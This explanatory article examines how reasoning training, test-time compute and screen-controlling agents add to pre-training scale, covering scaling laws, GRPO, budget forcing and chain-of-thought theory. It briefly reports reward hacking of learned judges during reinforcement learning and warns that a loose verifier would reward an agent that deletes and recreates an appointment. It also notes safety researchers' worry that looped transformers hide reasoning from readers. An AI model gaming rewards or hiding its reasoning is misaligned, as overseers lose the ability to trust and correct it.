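# Longer thinking and computer use as additions to pre-training scale: how they work and how far their gains extend

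## The claim that thinking time and screen control add to scale

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build it in stages, starting with the broadest, pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of data. Until about 2024, the main way to get a better model was to scale this stage up with a larger network, more text and more computing power. Since then, developers have also trained models to write out long stretches of reasoning before answering, and have given them control of a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The usual claim is that both techniques raise what a model can do beyond what its pre-training alone would deliver. How far that holds depends a good deal on what "beyond" means, and people have used the word in at least three senses.

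### Pre-training and its price

Pre-training produces a base model, which engineers judge by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model receives the first three words, its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average of this value across all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and certainty about the right word gives zero. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

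Loss falls with effort in a very regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, and fitted the results with a power law. When data is plentiful and the developer divides the computing budget well between model size and training time, the loss L depends on training compute C roughly as

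$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where C_c is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens. The exponent is tiny, and most of the economics follows from that. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. The next 11% costs ten times as much again. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

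*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds to the formula a floor that the loss approaches but never passes. It also treats the formula as a local fit whose slope can change from one regime to another. Loss is an average over tokens, and the formula doesn't give the loss at which a model starts to prove theorems or fill in a tax form.

By 2024 the next steps on this curve had become expensive. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected developers to increase compute another hundredfold by the end of 2027, using clusters that cost tens of billions of dollars. On the 2020 exponent, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about a fifth. The supply of text was also a worry. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data,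 and that returns diminish if only one of them grows. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but Aschenbrenner cited academic work that found almost no further gain after sixteen passes. He called this shortage the data wall, thought the laboratories would probably get past it, and reported rumours that all of them were betting heavily on ways to do so, including reinforcement learning.

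Pre-training eventually got past the wall. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trends to figures that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published for 13 of its models. Loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the cause may be mundane. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter does not claim to be sure, but if this is right, much of the improvement in OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, when longer thinking and computer use arrived, came from something other than larger pre-training runs.

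### Two launches in the autumn of 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which is a model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make that text useful. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) centres on two charts in which accuracy climbs steadily, one with more reinforcement learning and the other with more thinking time. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, so here too each equal gain requires multiplying the compute, but OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pre-training. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74%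 with a single attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked among 1,000 attempts. The gains varied widely by subject. On a set of expert-level science questions, o1 raised GPT-4o's score from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology, and on some language tasks human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o. The non-profit ARC Prize pointed out that the whole procedure still relied on a fixed set of pre-training data.

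Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on 22 October with a public test version of a feature it called computer use. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) explains that the developer supplies the computer and sends the model text and screenshots of the machine's current state. The model works out how many pixels across and down the cursor must move, returns a command to click or type, and receives the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, carried over to other software faster than the researchers had expected. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use* (2024) gives a score of 14.9%, or 22.0% when the model could take more steps. The next-best system that worked from screenshots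 alone scored just under 8%, but both systems were well below the 70 to 75% that people generally score. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly between screenshots. It also clicked the button that stopped a recording while Anthropic's staff were filming a demonstration, and the footage was lost.

### The argument that a finished model has more to give

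The idea behind both launches was older. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered published results on what they called post-training enhancements: ways of prompting a model, giving it tools, letting copies of it work together, choosing among its answers or tuning it on better data. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz are not the same amount of progress, so the researchers compared enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the enhancement, and a plain model of the same family would need an estimated compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

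Most of the enhancements they could measure scored above 5, and many scored above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. The enhancements often made each use of the model more expensive, however. Four of their cases show the range.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per use, against the plain model |
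|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting (worked examples lead the model to write out its steps) | About 9 on two sets of mathematics word problems | None | 10 times |
| Verification (a second model scores 100 candidate answers and submits the best) | Over 26 on mathematics word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer (a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | No increase |
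| LATS (an agent that tests its own code and searches over alternatives) | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |

These numbers are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledged. They ran no experiments of their own, and many of the figures are lower bounds, taken from cases where a small enhanced model happened to beat a large plain one. The figure for chain of thought is probably too high, because Google had trained the large model in that comparison on too little data for its size, and the group found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. The measure can also produce extremely large values. For one combination of tuning and majority voting on a hard mathematics test, an extrapolated fit gave a gain of 1.2 million, mostly because extra training compute barely improved the plain model on that test. The gains also can't be multiplied together.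 The group suspected that the combined gain from several enhancements aimed at the same task would be much less than the product, but had too little data to check.

Aschenbrenner's essay of the following June turned this accounting into a forecast and renamed the idea "unhobbling". He argued that a model has abilities it cannot use by default, because its developers make it answer with the first thing that comes out and give it no memory or tools, and that removing these limits makes the abilities available. His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The same GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of METR's set of agent tasks on its own, 20% with the training OpenAI had given it by its release, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and surrounding software.

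Aschenbrenner's list of obstacles included two that concerned how models were used: they mostly did not think before they spoke, and they could not use a computer. A model in 2024 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought; a few million would correspond to months. An experiment from 2021 had found that, in the board game Hex, about sixteen times more computation during play could replace ten times more computation in training. If language models behaved the same way, he estimated, ten thousand times more thinking might be worth a thousand times more pre-training. The estimate depended heavily on that assumption, which was uncertain because Hex is a small closed game with a clear winner and because, as he conceded, models of the day went off track when they ran for long. He thought computer use was the more straightforward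 of the two, and he expected it to develop alongside longer thinking, since long projects on a computer need both. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had released a first version of each.

The companies' scientists still describe progress in much these terms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the field's many methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a great deal of data. Raschka similarly holds that pre-training supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it.

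Pre-training loss does not help measure the additions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI holds that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it either. So two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, a successor of o1, which had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. This is strong, direct evidence that something beyond pre-training scale contributed. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer thinking it made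 possible, and it leaves open what kind of addition this was.

### Substitution, multiplication and access

If researchers could measure the compute-equivalent gain of one technique on base models of every size, they could use the results to distinguish the possible meanings of the claim.

If the gain were about the same throughout, say 10, the technique would be a substitute for scale. A developer could use it or train a model ten times larger, and would choose the cheaper option. Which is cheaper depends on usage, because training is a single large expense, while thinking adds a small one to every question. In the verification case above, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, but used 200 times the usual computation per answer. That is worth paying for if someone has one important problem, but not for a service with a hundred million users.

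If instead the gain grew with the size of the base model, the technique would be a multiplier. Davidson and colleagues saw hints of this in 2023. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. If the additions are multipliers, they make pre-training more valuable, and a developer who stopped improving base models would find the returns on thinking time dwindling too. "Unhobbling" mostly fits this view, since a technique can only release an ability the model already has.

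In the remaining case, C′ does not exist because no plain model of any size could do the task. The technique then gives the model access to the task. A program that only emits text cannot book a flight on a website, however well it predicts the next word, until someone connects its output to a browser. Davidson and colleagues declined to calculate a gain for many agent systems because there was no plain model to compare them with. In such cases, it makes sense to ask which tasks have become possible and how reliably the model does them.

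Thinking time fits substitution and multiplication most naturally. GPT-4o already solved some AIME problems, so o1 improved on a score that was low but not zero, and it makes sense to ask how much larger a model without thinking time would have to be to match it. Experiments have to determine whether a given amount of thinking is always worth the same increase in scale, or worth more when the base model is better. There may also be problems that a network cannot solve in one pass at any practical size, and for those, thinking time would be a kind of access too.

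Screen control seems to give models access to more tasks, and Anthropic described it at launch as mainly "lowering the barrier to AI systems applying their existing cognitive skills" rather than greatly increasing those skills. But a model that can click is not yet a competent operator, as the gap between 14.9% and the human 70 to 75% showed, and closing that gap may depend on the base model and thinking time as much as on screen control itself. The screen is also seldom the only way to operate software. A command-line agent can use typed commands or code to do much of what people do by pointing and clicking. The claim that screen control opens new tasks is therefore strongest for software that has no other interface, and how much of the world's work runs on such software is an empirical question.

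Several kinds of evidence bear on this claim, each with different limits. Mathematical theory can prove that a certain type of network needs intermediate steps to solve a certain class of problem, which bears directly on access. But the proofs apply to idealised models and cannot show how often such problems arise in office work. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes, because researchers can hold a model fixed and vary its thinking budget, trade that budget against model size, or give the same task to a screen agent and a command-line agent. However, these experiments usually use tasks with answers that a program can check, and much real work cannot be checked that way.

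Benchmark records cover more ground and longer periods. But each new high score on OSWorld tends to come from a new base model with new training inside a new harness, so the record is good evidence that screen agents have improved but weak evidence about why. Trend analyses, which compare the pace of progress before and after reasoning models arrived, have the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, finds that progress sped up around that time, but notes that developers began spending more on inference, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. Studies of real work and research are the least controlled, because people choose which tasks to delegate and often fix the results, but only these studies can show whether gains on tests carry over to work that wasn't designed as a test.

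## How models are trained to think longer and to operate a screen

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. About four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released a comparable model and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and the training software adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. Developers now train models to operate a screen in much the same way, except that the attempts include clicks and keystrokes as well as text.

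### Learning from answers that a program can check

DeepSeek-AI started with the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual step of first tuning it on worked examples, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 512.

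A program then scored every attempt. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it compiled the code and ran it against test cases. Attempts also earned a second, equally weighted reward for using the markers properly. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. The company decided against using another neural network as the judge on these tasks because models in long training runs learn to exploit such judges' weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking.

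A raw score of 1 or 0 means little until one knows how hard the question was. DeepSeek-AI's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, handles this by comparing each attempt with the others at the same question. If the G attempts in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four attempts at a question all use the markers correctly, their format rewards are equal and cancel out. If only one attempt has the right answer, the remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three are right, each of those gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a success counts for more when it is rare. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the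 model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether training adds ability to the base model or mostly strengthens abilities it already has.

The advantages then drive the adjustment. Let ρ_i be the probability that the adjusted network would produce attempt i, divided by the probability under the network that actually produced it. The training software changes the network to increase the average, over all attempts, of

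$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

With a positive advantage, the expression grows as the attempt becomes more likely, but only until ρ_i reaches 1 + ε. This keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. With a negative advantage, the expression grows as the attempt becomes less likely, but only until ρ_i falls to 1 − ε. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek-AI replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If ε is too small, the learning signal from many tokens is lost, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable.

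Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. If a chain of thought contains a wrong step but still ends at the right answer, the update makes the wrong step more likely too. The method works because it averages over many attempts, and steps that help turn up more often in the attempts that pass. DeepSeek-AI tried using the intermediate reasoning as a further signal but found that it didn't help, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

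### Why the chains of thought grow

This process produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with voting over several answers. Its responses grew steadily longer over the same period, although no part of the reward was based on length.

Attempts probably get longer during training because those that check a result, or drop a failing approach and try another, are longer and pass more often on hard problems. Training makes passing attempts more likely, so the model checks its work more often and writes more. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections. In an example from about that time, the model twice squares an equation with nested square roots, gets an unwieldy fourth-degree polynomial, then stops and starts again from the original equation.

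A settings change late in the run gives more direct evidence that the extra length was useful. Up to step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI cut off every attempt at 32,768 tokens, and an attempt that hit the limit before answering could not earn the accuracy reward. It then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped. However, any attempt that passes is rewarded, so a model that needs fewer steps earns nothing extra by writing more.

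R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and was weak at ordinary writing. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Next it had the model generate many answers, and tuned the model on the best of them mixed with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports a total of about 800,000 samples for this stage. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

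DeepSeek-AI still uses much the same recipe. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on one of its recent models, lists no new algorithm after pre-training. The model still goes through supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning, followed by a stage in which it learns from other models' corrections of its own output. The changes are in the tasks and practice environments, which the company now generates automatically and in much larger numbers. Reflection, an American company, has scaled up the number of attempts. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps come to about 5.3 million attempts, while Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it generated more than 100 million in four weeks, on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Scores on its evaluations were still rising at the end. This is only one run, judged by the company's own choice of tests, but it suggests that DeepSeek-AI's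 first run was far from the limit of the method.

### Spending more computation on a finished model

A model that can reason at length can be made to spend more computation on a question in several ways. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, classify these methods by treating everything a model could write as a tree that branches at each token. Serial methods extend a single path through the tree. Parallel methods complete several paths and then choose among the results. Search methods compare unfinished paths and decide which ones to continue. Many real systems combine these methods, and a single "thinking budget" can refer to very different procedures with very different weaknesses.

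The most familiar serial control is the reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, come in three sizes with about five or six settings each. Developers teach a model to follow the setting during reinforcement learning. They state the effort level in the prompt and subtract a length penalty from the reward, with a larger penalty when the stated effort is low.

Suppose, for example, that two of four attempts are right, one after 2,000 tokens and the other after 8,000, and that the two wrong ones score zero. At low effort, the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, so the right answers earn 0.8 and 0.2. The longer attempt scores below the group's mean of 0.25, so training makes it less likely even though its answer was correct. At high effort, the penalty is only 0.01 per thousand tokens, so the right answers earn 0.98 and 0.92, and training encourages both about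 equally. After enough training, the model writes briefly when instructed to use low effort and at length when instructed to use high effort.

The effect of the length penalty depends on its size. In *e1* (2025), a small penalty shortened responses overall, but changing the effort value in the prompt did not affect their length. With a penalty ten times larger, changing the value did affect length. Developers use different formulas for the penalty. Reflection's is linear, while DeepSeek-AI's is exponential and takes effort as a number. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also adjusts for difficulty by multiplying the penalty on correct attempts by the share of attempts at that question that succeeded, raised to a constant power. With a power of one, a question that the model solves one time in eight carries an eighth of the usual penalty, which leaves the model more room to think about it. Whether users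 benefit from higher effort settings depends on the task, and experimental results are mixed.

#### Forcing a model to continue

A much cruder method needs no effort training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest procedure that would make a model improve with more thinking time. They chose 1,000 difficult questions, collected chains of thought for them from one of Google's reasoning models, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on the results. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Only 54% of the chains reached a correct answer, which the group accepted because it wanted the model to learn how to reason more than it wanted it to learn particular solutions.

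They then controlled how long the model thinks, using a technique they called budget forcing. To cut thinking short, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model gives the best answer it has. To prolong thinking, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" when the model is about to write it. In one example, the model was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It counted two and was about to stop, but after the software added "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

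On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, forced continuation raised the score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains flattened out by the sixth continuation, and too many continuations could trap the model in repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that most of the published curve's slope comes from cutting the model off before it has finished rather than from better thinking, since the score recovers as the limit rises towards the model's usual length. Beyond that length the results were erratic, with a fourth "Wait" helping and a fifth hurting. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that in models that had already learned to reason within a fixed budget, "Wait" led to more tokens but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking. On this evidence, budget forcing is more useful for setting the length of thinking in an experiment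 than for getting better answers.

#### Several attempts at once

A serial method follows a single path, so if the model misinterprets the problem early on, it has to detect the mistake itself. Parallel methods avoid this by starting each attempt from scratch. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A person or a program still has to pick out the successful attempt.

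Voting is the simplest way to choose an answer from several attempts. The software extracts the final answer from each attempt and submits the most common one. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts make voting more likely to choose the wrong one. Voting also doesn't work for tasks such as writing a long program, where two attempts are rarely the same.

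A verifier can find a right answer even when most attempts are wrong, but its mistakes matter more when right answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a set of tests passes all of those along with 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the attempts that pass are then wrong, and more sampling won't change that proportion. Where no such tests exist, a system can use a learned model to score the candidates and then submit the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. But a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that scores highly for reasons unrelated to being right. Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy rose with the number of candidates and then fell.

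Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that serial thinking beats parallel voting, but their evidence is weak because they tested the two methods on different models. Their tuned model scored higher than a vote over as many as 64 answers from the original model. However, tuning on the 1,000 examples had already raised the AIME score from 27% to 50% before any forced continuation.

Search uses its computation before any attempt is complete. At intervals, the system proposes several next steps, scores the partial solutions, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. This avoids finishing attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but the system must judge unfinished work, which is usually harder than checking an answer. It can drop the only line of reasoning that would have succeeded if it scores it too low early on.

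#### Working past the context limit

Long tasks are also limited by the number of tokens a model can read at once, because an agent's record of messages, tool results and its own reasoning keeps growing. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code deal with this. When the record reaches a threshold, for example 95% of the limit, the agent usually has the model summarise it and replaces the history with the summary. The next summary is then based on a record that already contains the previous one.

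The agent may still have the full history on disk, but the model no longer sees it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that making a fresh 100,000-token summary from 800,000 tokens of history at every call would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per query at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5. Compaction can also lose a great deal of information. When they placed 15,000 items in a model's context and told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list, the answers after compaction were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors at the same size. An arbitrary list is a harsh test because a summary normally keeps the gist and drops the details, but a debugging session can depend on those details.

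OpenAI has begun to move away from repeated summaries. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex with the September 2026 model can keep notes from one context window to the next, and the model can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes.

Another option is to divide the work among a team of agents, each with its own context, so that no single context has to hold everything. GPT-5.6's "Ultra" mode uses four subagents. Raschka expected it to score about the same as the highest single-agent setting, since the subagents mainly finish the work sooner. A team helps most when the parts of a task don't depend on one another, because agents have to wait when each step needs the result of the last.

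### Newer methods and what remains undisclosed

All these methods add computation by producing more text. GPT-6 Astra reportedly takes another approach. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, each token passes once through a stack of layers, so to compute for longer the model has to write a token and run the stack again. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the data through some of the layers several times before writing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which such networks matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several safety researchers objected to the design because the extra passes leave no readable text.

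OpenAI has acknowledged using the technique and said it limited that use to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Pachocki added that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, looping can account for only a small part of Astra's thinking, because generating a 10,000-token chain of thought runs the model's layers 10,000 times.

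Astra solves some problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. Raschka doubts that looping is the reason, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has less backtracking to write down. He compares two GPT-5.6 models. The smaller one, Luna, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody attributes that difference to a hidden process. His explanation fits the training, because reinforcement learning never rewarded length itself. But outsiders can't test it without details of the architecture, which OpenAI promised at the model's release to provide later.

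OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company's reasoning models still learn through reinforcement learning, but does not give the number of attempts, the mix of tasks, the reward or how the model learns its effort settings. Most published training recipes come from companies that release their models' weights. It is a reasonable but unconfirmed assumption that the leading closed models are trained in a similar way.

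### The loop that operates a screen

A screen agent still repeats the cycle of Anthropic's first version: screenshot, command, new screenshot. With each screenshot the harness also passes on the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model reasons about what it sees before it writes an action. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, reduce this to two alternating steps:

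$$\text{action}_t \sim \text{model}(\text{task},\ \text{history}_t)$$

$$\text{software}(\text{state}_t,\ \text{action}_t) \rightarrow (\text{state}_{t+1},\ \text{screenshot}_{t+1})$$

The tilde means that the model draws its action at random, according to the probabilities it gives to the possible actions. The history contains the screenshots and actions up to step t. The state is everything going on inside the software, but the model receives only the screenshot. If a file is still being saved in the background, or a window hides an error message, the model has to infer that or look for it.

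A model might be given the task "Move Thursday's dentist appointment from 2 pm to 3 pm". The first screenshot shows a calendar for the week. The model finds the appointment in Thursday's column and writes a command to double-click at 842 pixels across and 391 down. The next screenshot shows a form with a start time. The model selects that field with a triple click, types "3:00" and presses Tab. In the new screenshot, the field shows "3:00 AM". The model infers that the calendar uses a twelve-hour clock and interpreted the entry as morning, so it selects the field again and types "3:00 PM". It checks that the end time has moved as well, clicks the Save button, and uses one more screenshot to confirm that the appointment is in the right place.

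The agent would have saved the wrong time without the screenshot after the typing. But every screenshot takes time and fills up the context, so designers limit them. The agent that Aggarwal and Welleck built can send up to 16 inputs in a batch, with a screenshot only at the end. When it has accumulated twenty screenshots, it discards the oldest ten but keeps the text. Batching is safe for filling in a familiar form but risky when one input depends on how the software responds to an earlier one.

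### Learning where to click

Visual grounding means finding an item, such as a Save button, in a picture of the screen and giving its position. This requires precision because a button 24 pixels square takes up only 1/3,600 of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen. A model can choose the right next step and still fail because it clicks slightly to one side.

Some early agents worked around the problem with harnesses that drew numbered labels over the buttons and fields, so the model only had to name a number. This relied on other software to find every element worth labelling, which is difficult in a drawing program or a game. Other systems used one model to plan the task and describe the target in words, such as "the blue Save button at the bottom right", and a separate grounding model to turn the description into coordinates. The grounding model knew little about the task, so it struggled to find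 the target from a vague description.

Today's models write the coordinates as ordinary text tokens, such as "842, 391", so no special component has to produce them. Developers can therefore teach pointing with the methods they already use for language, by training the model to continue a screenshot and a description with the right numbers. They can also produce the training data in bulk without human labelling, because software records where its own elements are. A program opens a web page, takes a screenshot, reads the name and position of each button from the page's code, and stores each pair as a question and answer.

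Grounding has improved a great deal. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate small elements in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for Astra, both without tools. Each test item requires a single location, so the benchmark does not measure whether an agent chooses the right thing to click or recovers from a miss.

### Practice in simulated software

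Examples of good clicks do not teach a model what to do when a form records 3:00 as 3 am, so developers use reinforcement learning again. They run copies of real or imitation software, usually on virtual machines, and each exercise needs a task, a starting state and a verifier. In the calendar example, the setup program would create an appointment on Thursday at 2 pm. When the agent stops, the verifier would check the calendar's database and award a point if the appointment starts at 3 pm and nothing else has changed. Several copies of the model can attempt the task from the same starting state, and developers then apply the same group-relative calculation as for mathematics problems.

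The verifier's last condition matters because an agent could delete the appointment and create a new one at 3 pm, losing the dentist's address. If the verifier only checks for an appointment at the right time, training will reward that shortcut. Computer tasks have many such side effects, so they are harder to check than the final number in a calculation. They are also slower, because the software has to load, respond and return to its starting state for the next attempt.

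Aggarwal and Welleck credit much of the progress of the last two years to automated pipelines that generate tasks, set up the environments and check the outcomes. They describe this as the stage after grounding, and regard speed as the next one. The scale is hard to judge from outside, but one reported purchase gives a hint. OpenAI bought tens of thousands of small Apple computers for reinforcement learning, according to press reports that Raschka cites in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). These give the model real machines to practise on, and are not used for the heavy calculation of training.

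This training combines longer thinking with screen control. The agent writes a chain of thought before each action, and the reward at the end applies to the whole episode, so the training reinforces useful thoughts as well as useful clicks. The model that solves mathematics problems now also operates the computer, and it can apply the habits of checking and backtracking it learned elsewhere to a confusing dialog box. Thinking before every action also takes time. At 65 tokens a second, the speed that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, even 500 tokens of thought before each of 30 actions adds almost four minutes to a task that a person might finish in two minutes.

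## What theory predicts about longer thinking and longer tasks

Longer thinking spreads a model's work over thousands of tokens, and computer use spreads it over dozens of actions. The extra steps can help because a sequence of steps can carry out computations that do not fit into one, but each step is also another chance to make a mistake. Theorists have proved a good deal about the benefit, though only for simplified networks. The harm follows from basic arithmetic, but it is difficult to get the assumptions right.

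### What written steps make computable

A standard transformer runs its fixed stack of layers once for each token. Each layer processes the whole input in parallel, using only the output of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can perform in one pass, however long the input is. The model can continue those steps in the next pass by writing a token and reading it back.

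Some problems seem to need such a sequence. One example is tracking five cups in a row through a list of moves, each of which rearranges all five. The natural way to find where a cup ends up is to keep track of the order after every move. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without intermediate steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five positions at random, while networks that wrote out the order after each move could solve it. The group also used the intermediate orders as training labels without letting the network write them down before answering. That worked much less well, so the benefit of the chain did not come only from richer training data. Shallow networks could add up moderately long lists of numbers modulo seven without a chain.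 That task looks just as sequential, but a network can add different parts of the list in parallel.

Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the proof, each token stands for one gate. The transformer looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens, computes the gate's output and writes it down for later gates to use. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had already shown that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with t written steps. How much computational power the written steps add depends on how their number grows with the length of the input, n.

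| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that shallow circuits can solve, which leaves out the cups |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that benefits |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

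The gaps between the rows depend on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal expected the last row to be unattainable in practice, because it can require a huge number of passes through a large model. The table describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a deep network can handle a short list of cup moves in one pass.

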